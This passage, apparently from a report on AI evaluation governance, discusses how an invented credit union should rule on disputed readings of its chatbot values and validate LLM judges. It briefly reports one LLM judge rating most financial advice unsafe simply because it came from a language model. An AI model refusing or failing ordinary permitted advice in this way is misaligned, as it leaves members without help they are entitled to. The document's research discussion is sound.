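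An ethics officer at the credit union who wanted the chatbot to give a warning would have a similar incentive to call the lack of one a legal risk. If the lawyer agreed, the chatbot would start giving warnings, but it might stop as soon as another lawyer decided that leaving them out was lawful. The directors would never have discussed whether being straight requires a warning.

Several interviewees thought it was right that their role was only to provide information. One was frustrated that product teams compromised on ethics to move faster, but still believed that product managers should decide, because a model also has to be useful and affordable. This is a reasonable view of the ethics officer's position, since the officer's claim rests on knowledge gained through training in ethics, like the debt specialist's claim from expertise. But it doesn't follow that the product team is entitled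 to decide what a promise to members requires. The team's authority over the chatbot comes from the directors, who can limit it.

Ahlawat and colleagues did not seek out legal or policy teams, so they heard mostly one side of these disputes. More recent interviews suggest that many firms haven't made clear who is responsible. McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025), in *Trust and Transparency in AI*, interviewed 15 people in AI-related jobs in Ireland and the United Kingdom, whom they found through their own professional networks. Ten said that lines of responsibility needed to be clearer, and ten described departments that worked in isolation. Thirteen said that companies were rushing to adopt AI without properly considering the risks. Only three mentioned AI councils or steering committees.

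If the credit union leaves authority unclear, whoever controls the release date will probably end up with it. The ethics officer could report that 30 replies fail the test, and the chatbot could still launch on schedule. The directors should therefore state in writing whose reading the test applies and who can stop a release when the chatbot fails.

### Four conditions for a fair ruling

Even if the directors are entitled to make the ruling, they can make it badly. *Who decides who goes first?*, which is about allocating health care, argues that the choice of decision-maker should depend on who can meet the requirements of a fair and legitimate decision. The best-known list of such requirements also comes from health care.

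Health systems and insurers cannot pay for every treatment, and people disagree about what to leave out. Badano (2017), in *If You’re a Rawlsian, How Come You’re So Close to Utilitarianism*, describes three typical conflicts:

- how much priority the sickest patients should have when the same money would produce more health elsewhere
- when small benefits to many people outweigh a large benefit to a few
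- whether to give everyone a fair chance of some benefit or to spend the money where it achieves most.

The philosopher Norman Daniels argued that theories of justice are too general to settle such conflicts, so a fair process must settle them. *Accountability for Reasonableness as a Framework* recounts that he and the psychiatrist James Sabin proposed one in a 1997 article on health insurers. Their framework, called accountability for reasonableness, has four conditions. Badano reports that the British National Health Service, the Mexican government and the World Health Organization have used it as a guide.

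| Condition | What it requires | What the credit union could do |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Decision-makers publish their decisions and the reasons for them | Publish the disputed reply, the ruling, the reasons and the 12–8 split |
| Relevance | The reasons are ones that fair-minded people can accept as relevant | Accept "members know their own budgets best" as a reason, but not "the head of lending dislikes warnings" |
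| Appeal and revision | People can challenge a decision, and decision-makers can change it | Let a member who took out a loan after such a reply ask for a new ruling |
| Enforcement | Someone makes sure that decision-makers meet the other three conditions | Have members elect a separate committee to check on the directors |

Publicity is the easiest condition to meet, but the timing matters. The Israeli committee published transcripts of its discussions late, and *Public legitimacy of healthcare resource allocation committees* argues that publicity is worthwhile only while the topic is still relevant. If the credit union explains its ruling a year after making it, many members will already have taken out their loans.

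Critics have concentrated on relevance. Badano argues that it excludes too little, because so many considerations have some bearing on value for money in health care. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which decides what treatments the National Health Service in England should fund, gives cost-effectiveness special importance but has gradually added other considerations, such as the severity of a disease, innovation and extra priority for disadvantaged groups. The framework has no rule for weighing these considerations against one another, so officials must rely on intuition. Badano, following the philosopher John Rawls, warns that intuitive judgements can conceal the influence of custom and vested interests.

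The credit union could easily have this problem. A warning might reduce income from loans, and that income pays for services to members, so a fair-minded person could accept the loss as relevant. Candour and the member's freedom to choose are relevant too. The directors could list all three and rule against a warning, and nobody could tell whether the income had decided it. It would help if the directors also had to say which consideration was decisive and what evidence would have changed their minds.

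Relevance also depends on who counts as fair-minded. *Public legitimacy of healthcare resource allocation committees* notes that the framework doesn't say who should decide this, so a committee can exclude patients as biased and still consider itself fair. *Public involvement in the priority setting activities* examined a programme in Ontario, Canada, that managed waiting times without involving the public in decisions. It judged the condition only partly met, because nobody could know whether the public would have chosen or applied the same reasons as the experts.

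*The ethical canary* raises the more basic difficulty that people disagree about fair procedures as well as fair outcomes. A member might consider any ruling by the directors unfair unless the members had voted on it. The paper also mentions critics who object that the framework disregards some kinds of reason, including religious ones. If a member believes on religious grounds that lenders should never encourage people in debt to borrow at interest, the directors would have to decide whether that reason counts before weighing it.

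These criticisms show that directors can meet all four conditions on paper and still rule in their own interest. But the conditions make that harder to hide, and they give the losing eight something definite to complain about. If the directors published no reasons or allowed no appeal, the eight would have much less reason to accept the ruling.

### Whether fair procedure wins people over

Daniels and Sabin also expected their conditions to make decisions more acceptable to the people affected. This is partly a prediction about behaviour, which researchers can test. *Does accountability for reasonableness work?* is a protocol for studying how well the framework worked in the groups that bought health care for local areas of England at the time, and it reports no results.

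Psychologists have studied since the 1970s whether people consider a procedure fairer when they have a say in it. *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (Lind, Kanfer and Earley, 1990) reports an experiment in which the experimenter set people a target for a task. Some could give their views before the target was set, others only afterwards, when it was too late to change anything, and the rest had no say. Those who spoke beforehand considered the procedure fairest, but those who spoke afterwards still considered it fairer than those who had no say did.

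People can think a procedure was fair and still reject its result. In a series of experiments, Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues (2019, *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance*) found that fair procedures made people more willing to accept a decision, but that whether they liked the outcome mattered far more. They concluded that democratic governments can gain little acceptance through procedures.

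Those studies concerned public decisions and laboratory tasks, not a lender's chatbot. If the findings carry over, a fair hearing will make the eight somewhat more willing to accept the ruling, but most will still dislike it. The directors shouldn't treat that dislike as proof that the procedure failed. A lack of complaints wouldn't prove it was fair either, because people in the experiment gave some credit for fairness even to a hearing that could not affect the result.

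### Consultation and a share in the decision

An organisation can exploit that effect by inviting people to speak after it has made up its mind. Sherry Arnstein, who had worked on American urban programmes, described the problem in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), using a ladder of eight rungs from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. She placed consultation in the middle, among the forms of "tokenism", because people who are only consulted have no assurance that anyone will act on what they say. People gain real power from partnership up.

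The credit union's workshop was a consultation. Ten members judged cases and helped to draft criteria, but the directors could have ignored everything they said. The members would have shared in the decision if, for example, a ruling had needed a majority of them as well as the directors' approval. A practical test is whether the members could have changed or blocked the result without the directors' consent, which a language model playing a member certainly couldn't do.

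More recent standards for health care come closer to giving the public a share in decisions. *What justifies public engagement in health financing decisions?* discusses the report *Open and inclusive*, which adds "voice" to requirements much like those of Daniels and Sabin. Voice means that the public can take part directly in a decision and influence its outcome, and organisers bring in people who wouldn't normally contribute. Influence is weaker than a vote or a veto, but requiring it rules out consulting people about a decision already made.

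In *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) warn of "participation-washing", in which companies can use people's involvement to make a system look more democratic than it is. The credit union could truthfully announce that ten members had helped to develop its test without mentioning that seven of them opposed the ruling. Those seven would then be worse off than if they had stayed away, because the credit union would be using their names to defend a decision they had argued against. The credit union could prevent this by publishing the split or by letting participants add their own statement to the ruling.

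Consultation can still be useful. In the workshop, one member's remark about a misleading monthly figure led compliance staff to add the total cost of the loan, though the member had no power to insist on the change. Consultation becomes harmful when it is presented as consent.

Community members can also help choose what a value means. Johnson and colleagues, for example, used community-informed rubrics to evaluate AI-generated images of cultural artifacts. Helping to define a good image gives people more influence than rating finished images, because the definition determines which ones pass. But they share in the decision only if they can also reject the rubric that researchers make from their contributions. The food charity that built an algorithm with its stakeholders shared some of this power by letting them set the weights of their votes, but its staff still made the final choice of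 recipient.

### Outsiders who interpret a company's values

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, lets an outside panel, the Oversight Board, interpret its values and overrule it on individual posts. Before Meta, then called Facebook, set up the Board, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that private companies shouldn't make so many important decisions about speech on their own (Facebook, 2019). The Board would apply the company's values, and its decisions would bind the company "even if I or anyone at Facebook disagrees".

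The task of Facebook's Oversight Board resembles ruling on disputed cases in a behavioural test. Facebook's *Establishing Structure and Governance for an Independent Oversight Board* (2019) listed reasons for sending the Board a case, including disagreement about the company's decision, uncertainty about what its policy required, and a conflict between equally important values in which a reasonable person could see both sides.

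The Oversight Board's charter (2023) gives it the power to interpret Meta's content policies "in light of Meta's articulated values". A panel tries to reach consensus and decides by majority if it can't. It may publish the minority's reasons. Earlier decisions count as highly persuasive in similar cases, but only some of what the Board decides binds Meta.

| What the Board decides | Does it bind Meta? |
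|---|---|
| Whether a particular post stays up | Yes, unless carrying out the decision could break the law |
| What should happen to identical posts in a similar context | Meta must consider whether it is feasible to treat them the same way |
| Recommendations on rules and enforcement | No, but Meta must respond publicly |
| Opinions on policy that Meta requests | No |

This division would greatly affect the score in a behavioural test. In the credit union's test, all 100 replies pass under the narrower definition of "straight", though 30 of them lack a warning. If an outside panel could bind the credit union only on single replies, a ruling that one of them fails would lower the score to 99%. If the panel could bind it on the criterion, a ruling that replies must include a warning would lower the score to 70%. A panel meant to settle what a value means therefore needs authority over criteria.

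The Oversight Board has had some influence without that authority. Its review of its first five years, *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, reports that Meta has implemented 75% of more than 300 recommendations. This figure doesn't show how important those recommendations were, or whether Meta would have made some of the changes anyway. The review also acknowledges that the Board relies on Meta's cooperation and "never gets as much access or influence as it would like". No other social media company has set up anything similar.

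Meta can also rewrite the rules that the Board interprets. On 7 January 2025, it changed its hateful conduct policy and how it enforces its rules. The Oversight Board's *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms* criticised the company for announcing the changes "hastily", outside its regular procedure. The credit union's directors could likewise respond to an unwelcome ruling by rewording the value statement. They are entitled to do that, but members should be able to see that they have done it.

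The outsiders sometimes look beyond the company's text, too. In the same set of decisions, the Board found that two posts showing South Africa's apartheid-era flag broke one of Meta's rules, but a majority let them stay up because of international standards on freedom of expression. The Board's charter does require it to pay attention to human rights norms. A credit union that appoints outsiders should similarly decide beforehand whether they may look beyond its value statement, for instance to a code of practice for lenders.

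Critics dispute how much good the Board has done. Verfassungsblog's *The Meta Oversight Board in the Trump Era* (2025) argues that the Board seems to be growing more permissive towards harmful or discriminatory speech. Jan Penfrat of the campaign group European Digital Rights told eNCA, in *Facebook 'supreme court' admits 'frustrations' in 5 years of work*, that moderation on Meta's platforms had got worse since the Board began. He thought effective oversight would need to be much larger and faster, and able to change how the platforms work.

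In 2026 the Oversight Board is still overruling Meta. Constantin (2026), in *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate*, reports that in September the Board ordered the removal of deepfakes of a Scottish councillor and a Muslim campaigner and made nine recommendations. In October the Oversight Board (2026) complained that Meta still had no public measures of how well it protects elections, which the Board had requested after Brazil's 2022 vote. The Board now takes cases about disabled accounts as well as posts, and announced an account case in December.

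The Board's future is less secure. Meta funds it through an irrevocable trust, so Meta cannot take money back over a decision it dislikes, and the trustees cannot remove members over their decisions on content. But Meta can decline to provide more money. Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* cites sources who say that Meta cut the funding significantly in 2026, may end it after 2028 and has been referring fewer cases. In *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*, the Board's co-chair Carozza announced that new money would keep it running through 2028. The sum was 13 million dollars, according to heise online's *Meta's Oversight Board receives another 13 million US dollars*. Quartz (2026) reports that an earlier commitment was for at least 30 million dollars a year over three years.

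If the credit union sets up an outside panel, the directors shouldn't be able to end it by letting its budget run out. They could fund it several years in advance and let the members vote on renewal.

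## Putting a ruling into the test and keeping it open to revision

Once the directors of the invented credit union rule on a disputed reading, the people who run the test must apply the ruling to every reply it affects. They must rewrite the criterion, check that human raters and any LLM judge follow it, and keep a record that lets someone challenge the ruling later. A mistake in any of these steps can undo the ruling without anyone noticing.

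### Four ways to record a disputed case

Suppose the credit union's full test has 200 cases. Staff agree on how to judge 160 of them, and the model passes 144 of those. The other 40 are messages from members in distress, where legal and frontline staff read "respect" differently. Legal staff want a reply that contains nothing a member could quote as an admission of fault. Frontline staff want one that acknowledges the member's trouble before discussing figures. The model's replies are cautious and rather cold, so 34 of the 40 pass under the legal reading and only 12 under the frontline reading.

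The model therefore passes 178 of 200 cases (89%) under the legal reading and 156 (78%) under the frontline reading. If the credit union requires a score of at least 85% for release, it can release this model only under the legal reading.

The testers could record the 40 cases in four ways:

| Record | How the testers score the 40 cases | Score |
|---|---|---|
| One label | By the legal reading, or by the frontline reading | 89% or 78% |
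| Share of raters | Each reply earns the share of raters who pass it (here half are legal and half frontline) | 83.5% |
| Set of acceptable verdicts | A reply passes if either reading would pass it | 89% to 92% |
| Exclusion | They leave the 40 cases out | 90% of 160 |

The third score is a range because a reply can satisfy both readings. Of the 40 replies, 34 satisfy one reading and 12 satisfy the other, so between 6 and 12 satisfy both.

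Reporting a single label is honest once there has been a ruling, provided the results state which reading the label is based on. Doing so earlier would present one side's view as a fact about the model.

The share of raters describes opinion accurately but is a poor basis for deciding on a release. Neither department thinks the model deserves 83.5%, and the figure depends on who did the rating. If each department votes as a block, a panel of two lawyers and one teller gives 85.3%, which is enough for release. One lawyer and two tellers give 81.7%.

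A test can reasonably accept more than one verdict if the credit union would be content with either kind of reply. For instance, the directors might rule that a kind opening is welcome but optional. But if each department thinks the other's verdict is wrong, accepting both makes the test easier without settling the disagreement.

It is defensible for testers to leave disputed cases out of the score while a ruling is pending, as long as they report how many they left out and what those cases were about. In this example, leaving them out gives a higher score than either department's reading does, because the model does worse on the disputed cases than on the rest. Members in distress can still receive the kinds of replies that the score leaves out.

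### Whether to report both figures after a ruling

Suppose the directors adopt the legal reading, which makes the official score 89%. One argument for also publishing the 78% is that the model's release depended on the ruling, and a reader who sees only 89% would not know that. Publishing both also shows the tellers how much their objection changes the score, and it saves work if the directors change their minds. It discourages abuse too, because directors who wanted an early launch would have to reveal that they had chosen the reading that allowed one.

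The argument against reporting both figures is that a ruling is supposed to settle which reading counts. If both appear in every report, managers can quote whichever suits them, and the losing side can reopen the argument at each release. Rating replies under a reading the credit union has rejected also costs money. The number of possible scores doubles with each two-reading dispute, so ten separate disputes would allow 1,024 different scores.

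The credit union can meet most of these objections by letting only the official score decide the release and reporting the other in a note. It could limit such notes to disputes that would change the release decision on their own, as this one would. The directors should also commit to the 85% threshold before they see any scores. Otherwise they could adopt the frontline reading and then lower the threshold to 75%, which would have the same effect as ruling for legal.

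### Validating an LLM judge when two verdicts can be right

The credit union may want an LLM judge so that it can test each new version of the chatbot cheaply. The usual way to choose one is to have several people label a sample of replies, reduce their labels to one per reply, and pick the judge that matches those labels most often. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) shows that this method can select a bad judge when more than one verdict is reasonable.

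A test can ask raters for a verdict by forced choice or with a response set. In forced choice, a rater must pick one option. With a response set, the rater picks every option that seems reasonable, so someone who could accept either verdict ticks both "pass" and "fail". Forced choice hides that the rater found both acceptable, and people and language models may break the tie differently.

In a hypothetical set of 100 replies, 80 have a clear verdict and 20 could reasonably pass or fail. When people have to choose, they mark those 20 as fails. Judge A assesses all 100 replies as people do, but passes the 20 ambiguous ones when it has to choose. Judge B gets ten of the clear replies wrong, but fails the 20 ambiguous ones, as people do. Judge A matches the human labels 80% of the time and judge B 90%, so the standard check selects judge B, even though it is the only one that makes real mistakes.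 With response sets, which record every verdict a rater considers reasonable, judge A would match people on all 100.

In experiments with 11 rating tasks and nine commercial language models, the standard approach selected judges that performed up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets. An earlier version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, describes the judges' two jobs, which were to make the same decisions as people about which outputs to block and to estimate how many outputs had some property. On the task of rating whether summaries were fluent, GPT-3.5 Turbo ranked highest on a common measure of agreement, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the most accurate estimate of the share that were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo added 28 percentage points to the error.

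Both jobs need a threshold. If six of 20 raters include "fail" in their response sets, the reply passes at a 50% threshold but fails at 25%. Guerdan and colleagues call the threshold "a policy determination". At the credit union, it determines how many people must object before a reply fails, so the directors should set it. An engineer who leaves the software at its default of 50% would be making that decision for them.

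The 31% is the largest gap reported and does not predict what the credit union would find. The tasks concerned properties such as relevance, fluency and toxicity. The datasets in the earlier version contained only forced choices from people, so the researchers had to assume how often a person who chose one verdict would also have accepted the other. They tried a range of assumptions. The gap between the standard measures and theirs grew as people accepted both verdicts more often.

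They first recommend telling raters how to resolve doubtful cases, for example by adding a clearly defined "maybe". Where that isn't possible, they recommend collecting response sets. An organisation that already has forced choices can ask raters for both a forced choice and a response set on a small sample. In the experiments, 100 such pairs worked almost as well as full data.

Before a ruling, the credit union could use response sets to see whether people firmly disagree. A lawyer who ticks only "pass" and a teller who ticks only "fail" firmly disagree, but if both tick both boxes, the directors may not need to rule. A ruling resolves the doubtful cases it covers, so the credit union can use forced choice for those afterwards.

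### Methods that infer one correct verdict

Some statistical methods accept that raters disagree but still look for a single right answer. Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026), in *STABLEVAL*, a paper from the machine learning conference ICML, present one for comparing AI systems. It assumes that every answer has a hidden level of correctness, such as incorrect, partly correct or correct. It then works as follows:

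1. For each rater, the software estimates how often they give each label to answers at each level. This shows who is strict, lenient or erratic.
2. It uses these estimates to calculate the probability that an answer is at each level, given the labels it received.
3. The answer earns credit according to those probabilities. If a correct answer is worth 1 and a partly correct one 0.5, an answer with a 60% chance of being correct and a 40% chance of being partly correct earns 0.8.
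4. A system's score is the average credit of its answers.

The first two steps repeat until the estimates settle. The aim is a ranking of systems that stays the same when some raters drop out. On MT-Bench, where raters were unanimous on only 16.6% of answers, rankings varied less under STABLEVAL than under majority vote, with an average standard deviation in a system's rank of 0.197 compared with 0.259. On two other datasets the rankings never changed under either method, and on a small medical dataset with two raters, STABLEVAL was less stable than majority vote.

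The credit union has a threshold to meet, so the score matters more to it than the ranking. On MT-Bench, STABLEVAL raised one model's score from 0.478 to 0.622, although no model changed rank. A change that large could easily determine whether a model is released.

The method doesn't suit a real conflict of readings, because it treats at least one side as mistaken. In the loan dispute, 12 people would pass the reply and eight would fail it. Suppose the software has estimated that each person is right 90% of the time, and that passes and fails are equally common. Its formula then puts the probability that the reply is good above 99.9%, because 12 people would have to be independently mistaken if the reply were bad, but only eight if it were good. But the eight didn't make independent mistakes, because they share a view of what being straight requires. If they dissent on every similar case,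 the software will also estimate that they are too strict and give their objections less weight.

Bonagiri and colleagues acknowledge that raters may not be independent, and warn that a misapplied model "could obscure genuine minority perspectives". The method makes more sense after a ruling, when each reply that the criterion clearly covers has one correct verdict. The credit union would still need many ratings from each person to estimate their rating habits reliably.

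### LLM judges with readings of their own

Replacing people with an LLM judge doesn't remove the conflict, because the judge may apply a reading that nobody at the credit union chose. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, May 2026) compared six language models as judges. Each judge answered six yes-or-no questions about each reply. Some replies were to requests for advice in regulated fields such as finance, or for automated decisions about people. Others were to requests concerning violence, self-harm, crime and similar subjects. The table gives the judges' agreement on the English replies, measured by Krippendorff's alpha.

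| Question about the reply | Advice and automated decisions | Violence and similar harms |
|---|---|---|
| Does it refuse? | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Is it safe? | −0.04 | 0.60 |
| Is it helpful? | 0.19 | 0.78 |
| Does it give warnings? | 0.13 | 0.52 |
| Does it explain its decision? | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Is it culturally sensitive? | 0.19 | 0.03 |

The judges agreed no better than chance on whether advice was safe. Some of the low agreement scores arise because most labels fell into one category, but the judges also gave different verdicts in about a quarter of comparisons. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of the advice unsafe, explaining that a language model shouldn't give such advice in regulated fields. If the credit union used this model as a judge without further instructions, it might fail a reply simply for discussing a loan, though none of the six parties to the dispute holds that view.

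Vishnubhotla and colleagues also read some verdicts by another judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, in English and Hindi. It was better at detecting what a reply contained than what it lacked. It rated one reply safe in English but its Hindi translation unsafe for lack of warnings. A criterion that requires a warning would therefore need especially careful checking. Several of the six judges were small or older models, so the strongest current models may do better.

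A long written standard doesn't make judges agree either. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), three models judged 5,000 responses against OpenAI's published rules for its models. Claude 4 Sonnet found problems in 48.1% of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 36.5% and o3 in 35.5%. The researchers checked the disagreements and found that most came from different interpretations of the rules rather than oversights. In one case, the judges disagreed about whether an answer on loan-underwriting algorithms needed a disclaimer. *SpecEval* (2025) reports that two judges' scores for the same model under the same rules can differ by more than 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. At the credit union, a gap that large could move a model from 80% to 89%.

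Worked examples help. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a test about human rights violations, adding examples to the instructions raised Cohen's kappa between ChatGPT and Gemini from 0.69 to 0.77. The credit union could similarly show its judge replies that the directors have ruled on. Agreement between two judges would still not show that either follows the ruling, since both could misread it in the same way.

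The credit union should therefore check the judge separately on disputed cases. Suppose the directors adopt the legal reading for the 200-case test, but the judge applies the frontline reading and makes no other mistakes. The judge matches the official labels on all 160 agreed cases and on six to 18 of the disputed ones. Its overall agreement is then 83% to 89%, which looks respectable, but agreement on the 40 cases that the ruling was about is only 15% to 45%.

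### Rewriting the criterion

The ruling also has to be written as a sentence that raters and the judge can apply. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) borrows two methods from American law. A legislature or agency can rewrite an ambiguous rule, or courts can keep the wording and follow established principles of interpretation.

The researchers took 56 rules from Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models and asked five open-weight models whether responses complied with each. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others on more than half of the conversations tested.

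To test rewriting, the researchers chose five rules that led to a lot of disagreement. One language model proposed new wordings, and another judged sample conversations under each wording, using 12 approaches to interpretation, such as following the letter of the rule or its purpose. The software kept the wording that produced the least disagreement. In a second version, the researchers trained the rewriting model and rewarded it for reducing disagreement while changing little of the text. They measured disagreement by entropy, which is 0 when all verdicts are the same and 1 when they split evenly. The table shows the average entropy on 5,000 new conversations.

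| The original rule requires a response to | The revised rule requires it to | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| "discourage and oppose" torture and cruelty | "not promote or condone" them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| "respect" privacy, property and other rights | "not infringe upon" them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| "respect" freedom of thought, speech and religion | contain nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
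| "minimize overall threats to humanity" | "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm" | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| "minimize long-term risks for humanity" | "prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks" | 0.337 | 0.016 |

The new wordings nearly eliminated the disagreement, but the first three turned a duty into a prohibition. If someone asks whether torture works, a neutral summary of the research arguably breaks the original rule because it doesn't oppose torture, but it complies with the revised one. Most of the seven people who compared the selected revisions with the originals saw no substantial change in meaning. But He and colleagues acknowledge that rewriting can shift a rule's meaning, and that greater consistency doesn't guarantee that a rule still does what its makers intended.

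The credit union would run into this problem if it asked software to find the wording of "is straight with members" that caused the least disagreement. The software might well return "says nothing false", which would settle the dispute in favour of the people who want the narrowest reading. The directors should first rule on what the phrase means, and the drafter should then use disagreement only to find unclear wording.

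The drafter must also not go further than the ruling. The directors decided that the loan reply can pass without a warning. The criterion "Gives no opinion on the loan" would be easy to apply, but it would fail replies that include a warning, and the directors never discussed those replies. A more faithful criterion is "States the total cost before the monthly payment. A warning about the loan is not required." The drafter can attach the disputed reply as an example of a pass and ask the directors whether the criterion gives the verdicts they intended on a few other replies.

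No wording will cover every reply, but principles of interpretation can help. He and colleagues kept five other rules unchanged and told the five models how to read them. On each rule, the models disagreed most, or nearly most, when they had no such instruction. Many of the 12 approaches to interpretation helped with a rule about not making assumptions about the user, but few helped with one about wanting only humanity's benefit. The credit union could tell its raters and LLM judge not to require anything the criterion leaves out. That instruction favours the letter of a criterion over its purpose, so the directors should approve it too.

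Testers need to check the judge again after any change to a criterion. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) compared an LLM judge's verdicts with the author's own on 30 parts of answers and found a kappa of 0.89. After the author added a verdict to the rubric for answers that contained an extra claim, kappa on a fresh sample of 30 was 0.45. Of the 12 disagreements, five were the author's errors, three were claims the judge had missed and four were borderline. The samples are small, but they show that an old agreement figure may not hold after the rubric changes, and that people also need practice with the new version.

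### A register of rulings

Legislatures and agencies leave documents that help courts work out what a law was meant to do, and American courts generally follow earlier rulings. He and colleagues point out that the process of writing rules for AI models leaves no comparable record. The credit union can keep one itself, in a register with an entry for each ruling. The entry for the loan dispute might look like this:

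| Part of the entry | Loan dispute |
|---|---|
| Case | A member in arrears asks whether to take a consolidation loan. The reply gives the costs and a debt adviser's name, but no warning. The full text is attached |
| Ruling | The reply passes. The new criterion is attached, with the old one |
| Reasons | Respect means giving members the facts and leaving the choice to them. This reason was decisive |
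| Dissent | Eight of 20 participants think being straight includes telling members when a loan looks like a bad deal. They wrote this part themselves |
| Decider | The directors, with the date, how each voted and whose advice they took |
| Not decided | Whether a reply may include a warning, and what to do when a loan's fees exceed the interest it saves |
| What reopens it | Members who took such a loan complain that the reply misled them; the law on financial advice changes; the value statement changes; a member appeals; or a year passes |

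The list of undecided questions keeps raters and LLM judges from applying a ruling to cases it didn't settle. Without the list, they could apply "no warning required" to a loan whose fees exceed the interest it saves, even though everyone at the workshop might have wanted a warning there.

When the directors make a ruling, they should write down what would reopen it. Otherwise they could dismiss every new argument as an old one, and the right of appeal would mean little. The conditions should concern new evidence or changed circumstances. A model's score of 84% isn't a reason to reconsider what "respect" means, though it may lead someone who wants to launch the model to find the frontline or legal reading more persuasive.

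Following earlier rulings makes the test predictable and saves the directors from hearing the same argument every month, but it can also preserve a mistake. The first rulings are the most likely to be wrong, because the directors make them before seeing how members react, and they become harder to reverse as later rulings rely on them. A fixed review date helps because the directors then reconsider a ruling without anyone first having to persuade them to reopen it.

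If the directors reverse a ruling, the testers should rescore the stored replies under the new criterion and label each score with the version of the criteria used. In the 200-case test, switching from the frontline reading to the legal one would raise the score from 78% to 89% without any change in the model. Without the version numbers, anyone comparing the two reports would think the chatbot had improved.
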